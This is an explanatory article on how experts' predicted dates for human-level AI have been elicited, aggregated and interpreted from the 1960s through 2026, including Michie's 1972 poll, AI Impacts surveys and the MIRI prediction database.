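# Expert predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, from the 1970s to 2026

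## What exactly have experts been asked to predict?

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years remained before computers would show intelligence at an adult human level, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the question has since moved from speculation into policy and strategy. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement over dates to different definitions of human-level AI, but they also report that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

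### Statements, surveys and running forecasts

Some predictions are public statements, in which one person volunteers a date in an essay, talk or interview and decides how to define the event. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Few public statements are this complete. Many give only a year, with no probability and no way to tell whether the predicted AI has arrived, which makes them hard to score later. People also choose whether to volunteer a date, so a collection of these statements is a poor guide to what the field as a whole believes.

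Surveys avoid part of this problem because everyone answers the same question at about the same time. The main series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has polled authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the series as the largest and longest-running of its kind. The respondents know the technology but are not trained forecasters. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge this limit in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Survey answers can also be out of date by the time they are published. AI Impacts collected its fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, notes that the answers were by then more than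 18 months old.

A running forecast has no such delay. On a platform such as Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, forecasters can revise their probabilities at any time, and the combined figure changes with them. But the questions are narrower, because someone must eventually rule on whether the event has happened (forecasters call this the resolution), and the platform has to write criteria that a third party can check. Sarma and colleagues argue that a narrower target is usually easier to meet, and that platform dates therefore probably run earlier than survey dates for broader targets.

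### The targets

Four names recur: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), full automation of labour (FAOL), AGI and transformative AI. HLMI has two quite different definitions.

Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They wanted a test of behaviour. They avoided "human-level" because they thought it would provoke resistance, and words such as "singularity" because these would have tied their questionnaire to one camp. AI Impacts later used the same name for a far more capable machine, and added "full automation of labour" (FAOL) as a second way to ask about human-level performance. "Transformative AI" goes back to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, and concerns effects on society more than abilities.

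| Target | Whose wording | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (weaker) | Müller and Bostrom | A machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ..." |
| HLMI (stronger) | AI Impacts, in Grace and colleagues | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" |
| FAOL | AI Impacts, in Grace and colleagues | "all occupations are fully automatable": for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
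| AGI | No agreed wording; OpenAI's version, in Sarma and colleagues | AI that performs "most economically valuable work" at or above human level |
| Transformative AI | Karnofsky, in Sarma and colleagues | AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |

The two definitions of HLMI differ widely. Suppose a machine could do the work of most professions, including accounting, teaching and programming, about as well as an ordinary member of each. It would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, but it would fail AI Impacts' if it could not wire a house, or could do so only at a higher price than an electrician charges. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a newsletter post on the 2023 results, Zvi Mowshowitz called the AI Impacts definition "a very high bar" and stressed that it covers all tasks, including physical ones. Müller and Bostrom later wrote that they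 might have done better to specify what "most" meant in their definition, and whether they had in mind most professions or the professions in which most people work.

Later summaries confuse the two definitions. For example, the RAND review's summary correctly defines HLMI in the AI Impacts survey as machines outperforming people at every task, but its methods chapter attributes Müller and Bostrom's wording to the same survey. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, as its human authors disclose. A reader who relies on the methods chapter will think that thousands of researchers estimated when machines would perform as well as a typical human, but they estimated when machines would outperform every worker at every task.

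The same review describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts tells respondents, for both of its targets, to "Think feasibility, not adoption." An occupation counts as automatable once machines could do it, even if every employer still prefers people. Respondents are also told to disregard any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, suspect that some respondents still read FAOL as a question about adoption. Respondents put HLMI and FAOL decades apart, though the two should fall close together, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the HLMI date is conditional on that assumption.

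The lag between feasibility and adoption can itself be forecast. Alexander gave a 25% chance that less than three years would separate AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance that the gap would be under ten years. Transformative AI would come after that gap. As Sarma and colleagues observe, an engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

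Of the four terms, AGI varies most in meaning. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% said such a system already exists. The share would presumably have been different under Alexander's 90% test, so a predicted date for AGI is hard to interpret without the definition used.

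### Median dates and years ahead

Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years. The usual summary is the median date, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The 10% date is the year by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance, and it shows how seriously they take an early arrival. For HLMI, the combined forecast in the 2023 survey had a 10% date of 2027 and a median date of 2047. A government that prepares only for 2047 ignores the 10% chance, by the researchers' own estimate, that HLMI arrives within four years of the survey.

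"Years ahead" means the median date minus the year in which the forecaster gave it. This number and the date itself can change by different amounts. Portfolio reports that the HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the late 2024 survey. The date moved 19 years earlier, but the years ahead fell by 27, from 45 to 18, because eight years had also passed between the surveys.

Survey designers extract these dates in two ways. A fixed-probabilities question names the chances and asks for the years. In plain words, the HLMI version runs:

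> In how many years do you think there will be a 10% chance that HLMI exists? A 50% chance? A 90% chance?

A fixed-years question names the years and asks for the chances:

> How likely is it that HLMI will exist within 10 years? Within 20 years? Within 40 years?

Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probabilities format, with a menu of years from 2012 to 5000 and a box for "never". AI Impacts randomly assigns half of its respondents to each format for the whole questionnaire. Its HLMI question includes a 40-year horizon because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which the researchers kept so that the rounds would stay comparable. Its other fixed-years questions mostly use 10, 20 and 50 years. Fixed-years questions produce systematically later dates. Grace and colleagues say in the preprint that they do not know which format is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

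### From three answers to one curve

In either format, each respondent's answers form three pairs of a year and a probability. The AI Impacts team first cleans the data. They discard incomplete answers and those in which the probability falls over time, since the chance that an event has already happened cannot decrease. If someone typed "2033" instead of a number of years, they convert it to 10. In the 2023 survey, they changed "never" to 100,000,000 years.

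Next they fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. Gamma curves start at zero today and climb smoothly towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, determine how soon and how steeply they climb. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually passes near the three points rather than exactly through them. Because every gamma curve climbs towards 100%, the method treats each respondent as sure that HLMI will arrive eventually. The curve also fills in dates that the respondent never gave. For someone who answers the fixed-years question with 5%, 10% and 20%, the fitted curve reaches 50% more than a century out.

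Finally, the team takes the mean probability across all respondents' curves for each future year, which yields one combined curve. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls this the aggregate forecast. The headline date is the year in which it crosses 50%.

A small example shows what this does. Let three respondents have median dates 5, 20 and 80 years away, and give each the curve

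F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

where t is the number of years from now and m is the respondent's median. This is the simplest member of the gamma family. At t = m the formula gives 1 − ½, or 50%, as it should.

| Years from now | Median 5 | Median 20 | Median 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 16% | 4% | 23% |
| 10 | 75% | 29% | 8% | 38% |
| 17.3 | 91% | 45% | 14% | 50% |
| 20 | 94% | 50% | 16% | 53% |
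| 80 | nearly 100% | 94% | 50% | 81% |

The averaged curve crosses 50% after about 17 years. The median of the three medians is 20 years, and their mean is 35. Any of these figures could be reported as "the experts' date", although all three come from the same forecasts. The 17-year figure also doesn't represent a majority view, because two of the three respondents give the machine less than a 50% chance of having arrived by then.

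The averaged curve reaches 10% in under two years, mainly because of the respondent with the earliest forecast, and 90% only after about 142 years, because of the respondent with the latest. The middle respondent's figures are 3 and 66 years. A wide aggregate forecast therefore reflects disagreement between people as well as each person's uncertainty.

If the third respondent's answer changes to "never", the averaged curve crosses 50% at about 23 years instead of 17, and the median stays at 20. The mean, with "never" entered as 100,000,000 years, jumps to 33 million. Grace and colleagues could therefore report that their results were insensitive to the size of that placeholder, but a plain mean of dates is close to useless here. Müller and Bostrom's data are skewed in the same way, but less severely, with a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for the 50% mark. Respondents could not predict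 an arrival much earlier than the present, but they could choose dates three thousand years away. Both figures exclude the "never" answers. Only 4.1% of respondents chose "never" for the 50% mark, but 16.5% chose it for the 90% mark, so the averages for the 90% mark omit about a sixth of the sample, all of it on the sceptical side.

Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is the median of individual answers about a machine that matches typical workers in most professions. AI Impacts' 2047 is the year when an averaged forecast curve crosses 50% for a machine that outperforms every worker at every task. The two figures differ in both the target and the statistic, so treating them as successive measurements of expert opinion is misleading. More precisely, the 2047 figure means that in October 2023 the averaged forecast of 1,714 published AI researchers gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047,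 provided that science continued undisturbed.

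## What did AI researchers expect before 2000?

Before Michie's poll, AI researchers made their predictions in talks, essays and interviews. The best known came from Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two of the founders of AI research in the United States, and the British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts. He places the peak of enthusiasm between 1956 and 1973, but found that later writers exaggerate some of the famous statements.

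### The predictions that the 1970s inherited

In a 1957 talk, Simon said that machines already existed that could think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" they would be able to handle the same range of problems that people had. He gave no year for this, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and a computer would write music that critics valued. Muehlhauser takes these shorter-term predictions as a sign that Simon expected very general machines within a few decades. The chess deadline passed in 1967, and no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997.

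Writers more often quote Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It comes from a passage in which Simon was working out which jobs people would still hold by 1980. His list included operating earth-moving equipment, some other manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting people face to face. Without that context, the statement looks like a forecast of human-level AI by 1980.

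He reasoned from comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker or machine should do the tasks at which its relative advantage is largest. Suppose one machine could replace either 60 bookkeepers or two bulldozer drivers. While machines are scarce, an employer gains most by using them all for bookkeeping, so people keep driving bulldozers even though a machine would do it better.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep their comparative advantage in many jobs. That doesn't quite follow, since people can have a comparative advantage even when machines are better at every task. A forecaster can consistently expect machines to be able to do all work and people to go on doing some of it. Read literally, Simon's claim resembles full automation of labour without the condition that machines be better and cheaper.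 It failed, because machines still couldn't do a great deal of ordinary work in 1980.

Good returned to the question four times in eleven years, so his statements show how one early forecaster's dates moved.

| Year | What Good predicted | His date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, with a range from 1972 to 1989 | 20 |
| 1962 | A machine that can design better machines and set off an explosive development in science | 1978 | 16 |
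| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | More probable than not before the end of the century | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | About 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

Good's 1959 estimate was 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that anyone succeeded within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he wrote that the main problem in getting there was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought one with the latent intelligence of a baby would then probably follow at many times the expense, and a small further increase would produce a baby Newton. People could teach that machine how it worked and ask it to design a better and cheaper one. He put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion.

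Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is a higher standard than human-level AI. His 1965 statement is the closest to a modern forecast because it gives a probability of more than half for a fixed deadline. His central date in 1970 was sixteen years later than his central date in 1962, so he thought the goal was eight years further away than he had in 1962. The latest date in his last range, 2004, has passed.

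Minsky's predictions were vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that period ended in the 1990s.

In a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky also offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1954 computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. He doubted that a 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. (Muehlhauser points out that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.) John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, called these "nice bets" and asked, "how long do we have to wait?" The same objection applies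 to most of the early statements, which described an achievement but gave a vague deadline or none.

Minsky probably did not make the most specific prediction attributed to him. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years and reach genius level within months after that. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this a little optimistic and asked for 15 years.

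The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count as a forecast. Minsky denied having said it. Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier report in their histories of AI that he wrote a rebuttal when the article came out. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article's factual errors also make Minsky's denial easier to believe. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the Moon alone for months, when by Crevier's account it could barely get down a straight corridor. However, little evidence survives of what Minsky did believe in 1970. He later recalled having favoured a range of four to 400 years, but the earliest record that Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it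 dates from 1981.

Some prominent researchers expected slower progress. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI methods at RAND. Muehlhauser judges the critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also notes that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no view on how soon human-level machines would arrive. The doubters may have had less reason to write their views down.

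### The poll of 1972

Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, established from archives that Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, first used his questionnaire on when human-level AI would arrive at a small conference in June 1972. Michie organised the conference, held at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, on the social implications of machine intelligence. He gave each participant two copies of the questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He later sent the questions to 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field", and reported the results in the *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973).

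The article describes the poll's method only briefly, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* calls it unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Powell's account indicates that Michie did. None of these sources explains how he chose the 67 respondents or whether anyone he approached declined.

Besides the question about adult human-level intelligence, Michie asked for estimates of the first significant industrial spin-off, and of when AI and brain research would begin to contribute to each other. Muehlhauser gives the results for the human-level question from a table in another paper of 1973:

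| Years until adult human level | Share of respondents | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 | 42% | After 2022 |

The shares add up to 101%, probably because of rounding. The ranges in the first column also simplify the choices respondents had. Powell describes a scale from five to fifty years, and Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts what appear to be only five options. If respondents had to tick one number on a short list, someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years had to choose 20 or 50. In that case, the "20 to 50" group ticked 50. AI Impacts likewise divides the respondents between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. On the same page, AI Impacts also says almost all of them expected to wait more than 20 years, which conflicts with the 27% in the table.

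The median is uncertain because the survey's answer options were coarse. Grace gives it as 50 years, or 2022, because the middle respondent ticked 50. If the respondents who ticked 50 held views spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014.

Michie does not seem to have asked for probabilities. The 42% is therefore the share of respondents who expected to wait more than 50 years, not the probability that the field gave to such a wait. A respondent who ticked 20 may have been nearly certain, or may have thought 20 years only slightly more likely than 50. Without knowing how confident respondents were, nobody can combine their answers into an aggregate forecast like those from the later AI Impacts surveys.

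The first bracket ended in 1992 and the second in 2022. When Grace wrote in January 2015, almost three quarters of the answers could still have proved right. Now that both dates have passed, the 59% of respondents who chose one of the first two brackets are known to have expected human-level machines too soon. The other 42%, the largest group for any single bracket, correctly said it would take more than 50 years. Their answer had no upper limit, so we can't tell from it whether they expected human-level AI in 2030, in 2300 or never.

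These answers look much more cautious than the public statements of the 1960s. Grace points out that the poll's fifty-year median was further ahead than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys, although its respondents had seen far fewer years of disappointment. By her count, the poll had 63 respondents, while a database of published predictions held only eleven others from before 1980. She concludes that AI researchers soon arrived at something like present-day views. As she acknowledges, public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys, so the contrast with the 1960s reflects who spoke publicly as well as a change of mind. The median also depends on how respondents rounded their answers.

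The timing may also have mattered. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill submitted a report on British AI research that recommended moving money away from robots and criticised Michie's work in particular. According to Powell, Michie knew by the time of the Serbelloni conference that he was about to lose funding. She argues that the participants' claims that it was "too early" to speculate were disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding. She does not extend this argument to the 67 people in the poll, but it was a bad time for the British respondents to make bold promises.

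Michie himself was fairly hopeful. In the *Nature* article he listed seven abilities that a basic artificial intelligence would need, including planning, recovering from errors and learning from past failures, and observed that each already existed in some experimental program. The least understood was inductive generalisation, or drawing general rules from examples. To show how much was missing, he compared the Apollo guidance computer, which could take a spacecraft to the Moon and back, with a machine that could go to the tobacconist's and back. The second task is much harder because a door may be locked or a staircase blocked, and no programmer can provide for everything in advance. He thought complete but primitive systems were "not very far off". He treated how long it would then take to raise them to near-human performance as a separate question, and wrote that an objective basis for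 predicting dates in general was "lacking at present".

He also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Most respondents thought success in AI would enrich human intellectual and cultural life.

### The Delphi study of 1973

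In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), a team from the Lockheed research laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute, asked about products, whereas Michie had asked about one distant goal. They divided AI into areas and imagined products that progress in each might yield. For each product, they asked experts in the field when a working prototype would exist and when it would be sold commercially. The experts also judged whether the applications were possible and desirable. Asking for two dates separates feasibility from adoption, a distinction that some respondents to much later surveys seem to have missed.

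The team used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed for long-range forecasting. In a Delphi study, the organisers collect anonymous answers and send back a summary of the group's response, and each participant may then revise their answers. The team described the procedure in IEEE Spectrum (1974). They drafted the list of products several times, tried the questionnaire on experts at the Stanford Research Institute and on specialists in the Delphi method, and then ran three rounds. Interviews after a round brought out comments that nobody had put in writing.

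The team acknowledged weaknesses in its survey. The three rounds took each expert about five hours, which was more than most could spare. Some participants who disliked part of the approach filled in the form half-heartedly instead of objecting. The team also asked participants to rate their own expertise, so that the best-informed answers could count for more. But true experts tended to underrate themselves and novices to overrate themselves, so most people were rated "moderately expert" and the ratings lost much of their use. The team tried to correct for this with a calibration technique, but did not think there was any valid way to solve the problem.

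Participants who have seen the group's answer may move towards it because of a good argument, or only because it is the group's answer. Agreement after three rounds is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered independently.

The study was optimistic about specialised products but made no promise about human-level AI. Powell notes the paper's "strong mood of optimism", and Michie later made it the only preparatory reading for a course he proposed at Edinburgh. Yet its abstract opens with the statement that machines were "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable to human thought. The paper also reprinted the table of results from Michie's poll, which the compilers of the later database apparently mistook for a second survey, as Grace noticed.

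The team listed the remaining obstacles in *IEEE Spectrum*. Computers could not find for themselves a representation that made a problem easy to solve. In speech and vision, they could not pick out the meaningful parts of a flood of data. Theorem-proving programs slowed down as they acquired more facts because they could not ignore the irrelevant ones. Understanding language required vast background knowledge. The article's example was a complaint about a car that runs over a toy in a driveway, in which three uses of "it" refer in turn to the accident, the toy and the driveway. Michie's article has a similar pair of sentences, in which the reader must decide whether "they" refers to city councilmen or to women who want to demonstrate. Both articles were right that this was a deep obstacle, as researchers needed more than forty years to build programs that could handle such pronouns reliably.

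### From five years to 500

By the early to mid 1970s, most AI researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be, according to the histories that Muehlhauser read. John McCarthy, who helped found the field and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, is one example. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had worked at Stanford, later claimed that McCarthy founded the laboratory in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. But in 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years". He said the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

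This is the earliest printed use of the range that Muehlhauser could find, but McCarthy already held the view before then. In April 1972, the same year as the poll, he told Michie ahead of the Serbelloni conference that the goal might take five hundred years or only five, because some of the fundamental discoveries had yet to be made and probably nobody had even identified the problems.

McCarthy's range of 1982 to 2477 is nearly impossible to refute and of little use for planning. But it reflects the idea that if progress depends on an insight nobody has had, the amount of work already done is little help in estimating the time remaining. McCarthy attached no probabilities to the range, so it has no median date.

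Published predictions then became very rare. Muehlhauser counts only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992 in the same database, and he knows of no survey between Michie's and one in 2005. There were probably more predictions than this, because Muehlhauser came across several in his reading that the database lacks, and its compilers mostly recorded what was easy for them to find.

Two of the three predictions are by Moravec and the third is by the AI scientist David Waltz. They worked from trends in computing power, without first asking what programs could do. The method needs an estimate of the brain's computing power, B, the power of a computer at a chosen price today, C, and the time d in which computing power at that price doubles. The waiting time is then

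T = d × log₂(B/C)

If the brain is a million times as powerful as today's machine, computers need about 20 doublings to match it, which takes 30 years at one doubling every 18 months. This date is fairly insensitive to errors in the brain estimate. If the brain is 100 times more powerful than estimated, the hardware arrives only about ten years later. The date also depends on the price of the computer. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected enough power for a humanlike machine in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

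The calculation predicts only when the hardware will be ready. Shannon had made this objection in 1963, when he wrote that even with as many circuit elements as the brain has neurons, "we would, by no means, know how to connect them up". A forecaster who uses the hardware date to predict human-level AI has to assume that the programs will be ready at the same time or soon afterwards. McCarthy's range instead assumes that the date depends on when researchers find the missing ideas.

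The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge also relied largely on the hardware trend. In 1993 he predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

### Was the boom of the 1980s about human-level AI?

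The gap in published predictions includes the years when AI first became a large business, growing from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Companies bought expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes.

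Muehlhauser thinks that few experts during this boom were predicting human-level AI in the medium term, and that investors and journalists were excited about useful, narrow programs. He therefore thinks it is mostly wrong to treat the boom and its collapse as a second failed promise of human-level machines, after that of the 1960s, although people who distrust AI forecasts often do. He calls the evidence mixed.

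The trade press mostly supports him. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by comparing "genuine intelligence" in a computer to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether a breakthrough was near, but the rest described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. It ended with a warning about exaggeration. Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, worried that "romantic expectations" would lead to disappointment, as they had before. Two years later the same journalist reported that Minsky and his fellow researcher Roger Schank considered expert systems largely 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. AI researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom. The moderator, Drew McDermott, spoke of "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in AI for more than about four years.

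The three published predictions also fit this reading. Moravec and Waltz based theirs on computing power and relied little on the success of expert systems. If the boom had persuaded many researchers that human-level machines were close, more of them would probably have said so in print.

The Fifth Generation project is the hardest case for Muehlhauser, because a government funded it with the stated goal of building intelligent computers. But in 1981 an "intelligent" computer could mean one that reasoned within a limited domain or accepted ordinary language, and neither amounts to human-level AI. Another reason for caution is that he relies heavily on histories by McCorduck and Crevier. Powell counts these among the early insider accounts that tended to celebrate the field's pioneers, and their writers might have remembered the researchers as more sober than they were. The warnings in *Fortune*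 and at the 1984 panel are better evidence, because they date from the boom. But they record the opinions of only a few senior people, and there is no known survey of researchers between 1972 and 2005, so there is no good way to tell how many of their younger colleagues expected human-level AI soon.

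## Was human-level AI always twenty years away?

People who distrust AI forecasts often say that human-level AI has been twenty years away for as long as anyone has worked on it. If they are right, predictions from every period should put it about twenty years ahead. Some well-known predictions fit this pattern, such as Good's four dates, which were between 16 and 35 years ahead, but others don't, such as the fifty-year median in Michie's poll. A fair test therefore needs a larger collection of predictions.

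### The MIRI database

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned such a collection when it was still the Singularity Institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the online literature from 1950 to 2012 and recorded 257 predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They counted any claim that narrows down what to expect of the future as a prediction, including the claim that AI is impossible, so only 95 of the 257 said when human-level AI would arrive. These are a small part of all public predictions, which AI Impacts put at around 1,300 by 2018, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

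Few of the 95 predictions came in a convenient form, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If the predictor had given a date by which human-level AI was 50% likely, Armstrong used that. He took the midpoint of a range and the median date from a group of experts. If someone had only given a date for AI slightly below or far above human level, he used it unadjusted, because the two kinds of prediction were about equally common.

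Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgement, because they could mean a range with its midpoint 15 years ahead or a deadline 30 years ahead. A handful of these judgements can change the result of a test of whether people say "twenty years".

### What Armstrong and Sotala found

The most common prediction was that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert" or "non-expert", 34 (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. These included 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%).

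Over a third of the predictions fall within a ten-year window, which is a real cluster, but almost two thirds fall outside it. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart, and seven predictions were for after 2100. A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), left out the dates beyond 2100 and still found a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Guessing "twenty years" for each prediction in the database would usually have been far off.

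Armstrong and Sotala discussed a possible motive for predicting that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away. A researcher who does so gets credit for working on something that will soon matter, and nobody can prove the prediction wrong during the researcher's current career. They called the expert figures weak evidence that experts prefer this range. They were more troubled that expert and amateur predictions were so similar, which hinted that both groups chose their dates in much the same way.

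They also looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, most of them made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. The number of years these failed predictions gave until human-level AI had a similar distribution to that in the other groups. They concluded that recent predictions might well suffer from the same biases and errors as the failed ones.

Research on expertise had led Armstrong and Sotala to expect poor predictions. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats, can be broken into parts and gives them quick feedback. Human-level AI is a single event that nobody has seen, and most people who predict it get no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also thought, as McCarthy did, that a date is especially hard to predict if it depends on a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved nineteenth-century problem. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when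 it will be solved.

### Do people predict AI just before they die?

The Maes-Garreau law is a rival explanation for the dates. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that an exciting future technology will arrive at the latest date still within their own lifetimes. For AI, their supposed motive is the hope that intelligent machines will save them from death.

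Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. For each, they calculated the difference between the predicted arrival of AI and the predictor's expected death. The Maes-Garreau law implies that this difference should be close to zero. It was five years or less, in either direction, for only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%), and some of those would have occurred by chance.

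AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, first published in 2015, describes another test of the law. If the law held, older people would give much shorter forecasts. Someone who expects to live to 80 would predict AI in fifty years at age 30, but in twenty years at age 60. The correlation between forecasters' ages and the number of years they predicted was −0.017, which is practically zero. A few individuals may still have reasoned this way, but the law does not describe forecasters in general.

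### The mistake about experts

The resemblance between expert and non-expert predictions became one of the best-known results of the 2012 paper, and the 2014 paper repeated it, but the result came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have columns for how each person had arrived at the prediction, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of these, headed "expert authority", marked exactly 62 predictions. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had probably misread that column.

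"Expert authority" seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained intuition, either the predictor's own or someone else's. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the doubtful *Life* article about Shakey, was classed as an expert, while the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were classed as non-experts. Five people, including Good and Moravec, were in both groups because the database held several of their predictions.

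Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries, with another 30 doubtful for other reasons, so the labels were related to expertise. But they were too unreliable to show that experts predict no differently from anyone else. Research on expertise, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, still gives a reason to expect experts to do badly at this task, but it doesn't show that they did.

AI Impacts found other problems with the data. Some entries were the combined results of large surveys, which the database treated as one person's predictions. Others were duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, or statements about something other than general AI. After removing these and adding a few that the search had missed, AI Impacts had 65 predictions.

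It also replaced Armstrong's single date with two: the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI will more likely than not have arrived, and the latest year for which it implies the opposite. Someone who says "AI will arrive in about 2045" gets 2045 for both, while someone who says only that there will be no AI by 2050 gets 2050 for the second and nothing for the first. Using two dates avoids a problem with the midpoint rule, which puts "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart. One weakness is that a person who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000.

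The median "more likely than not" date was 2037, compared with 2030 for Armstrong's dates. On this reading of the statements, the median prediction was 30 years ahead of when it was made, about a decade longer than the twenty years in the saying.

### Were the old predictions like the new ones?

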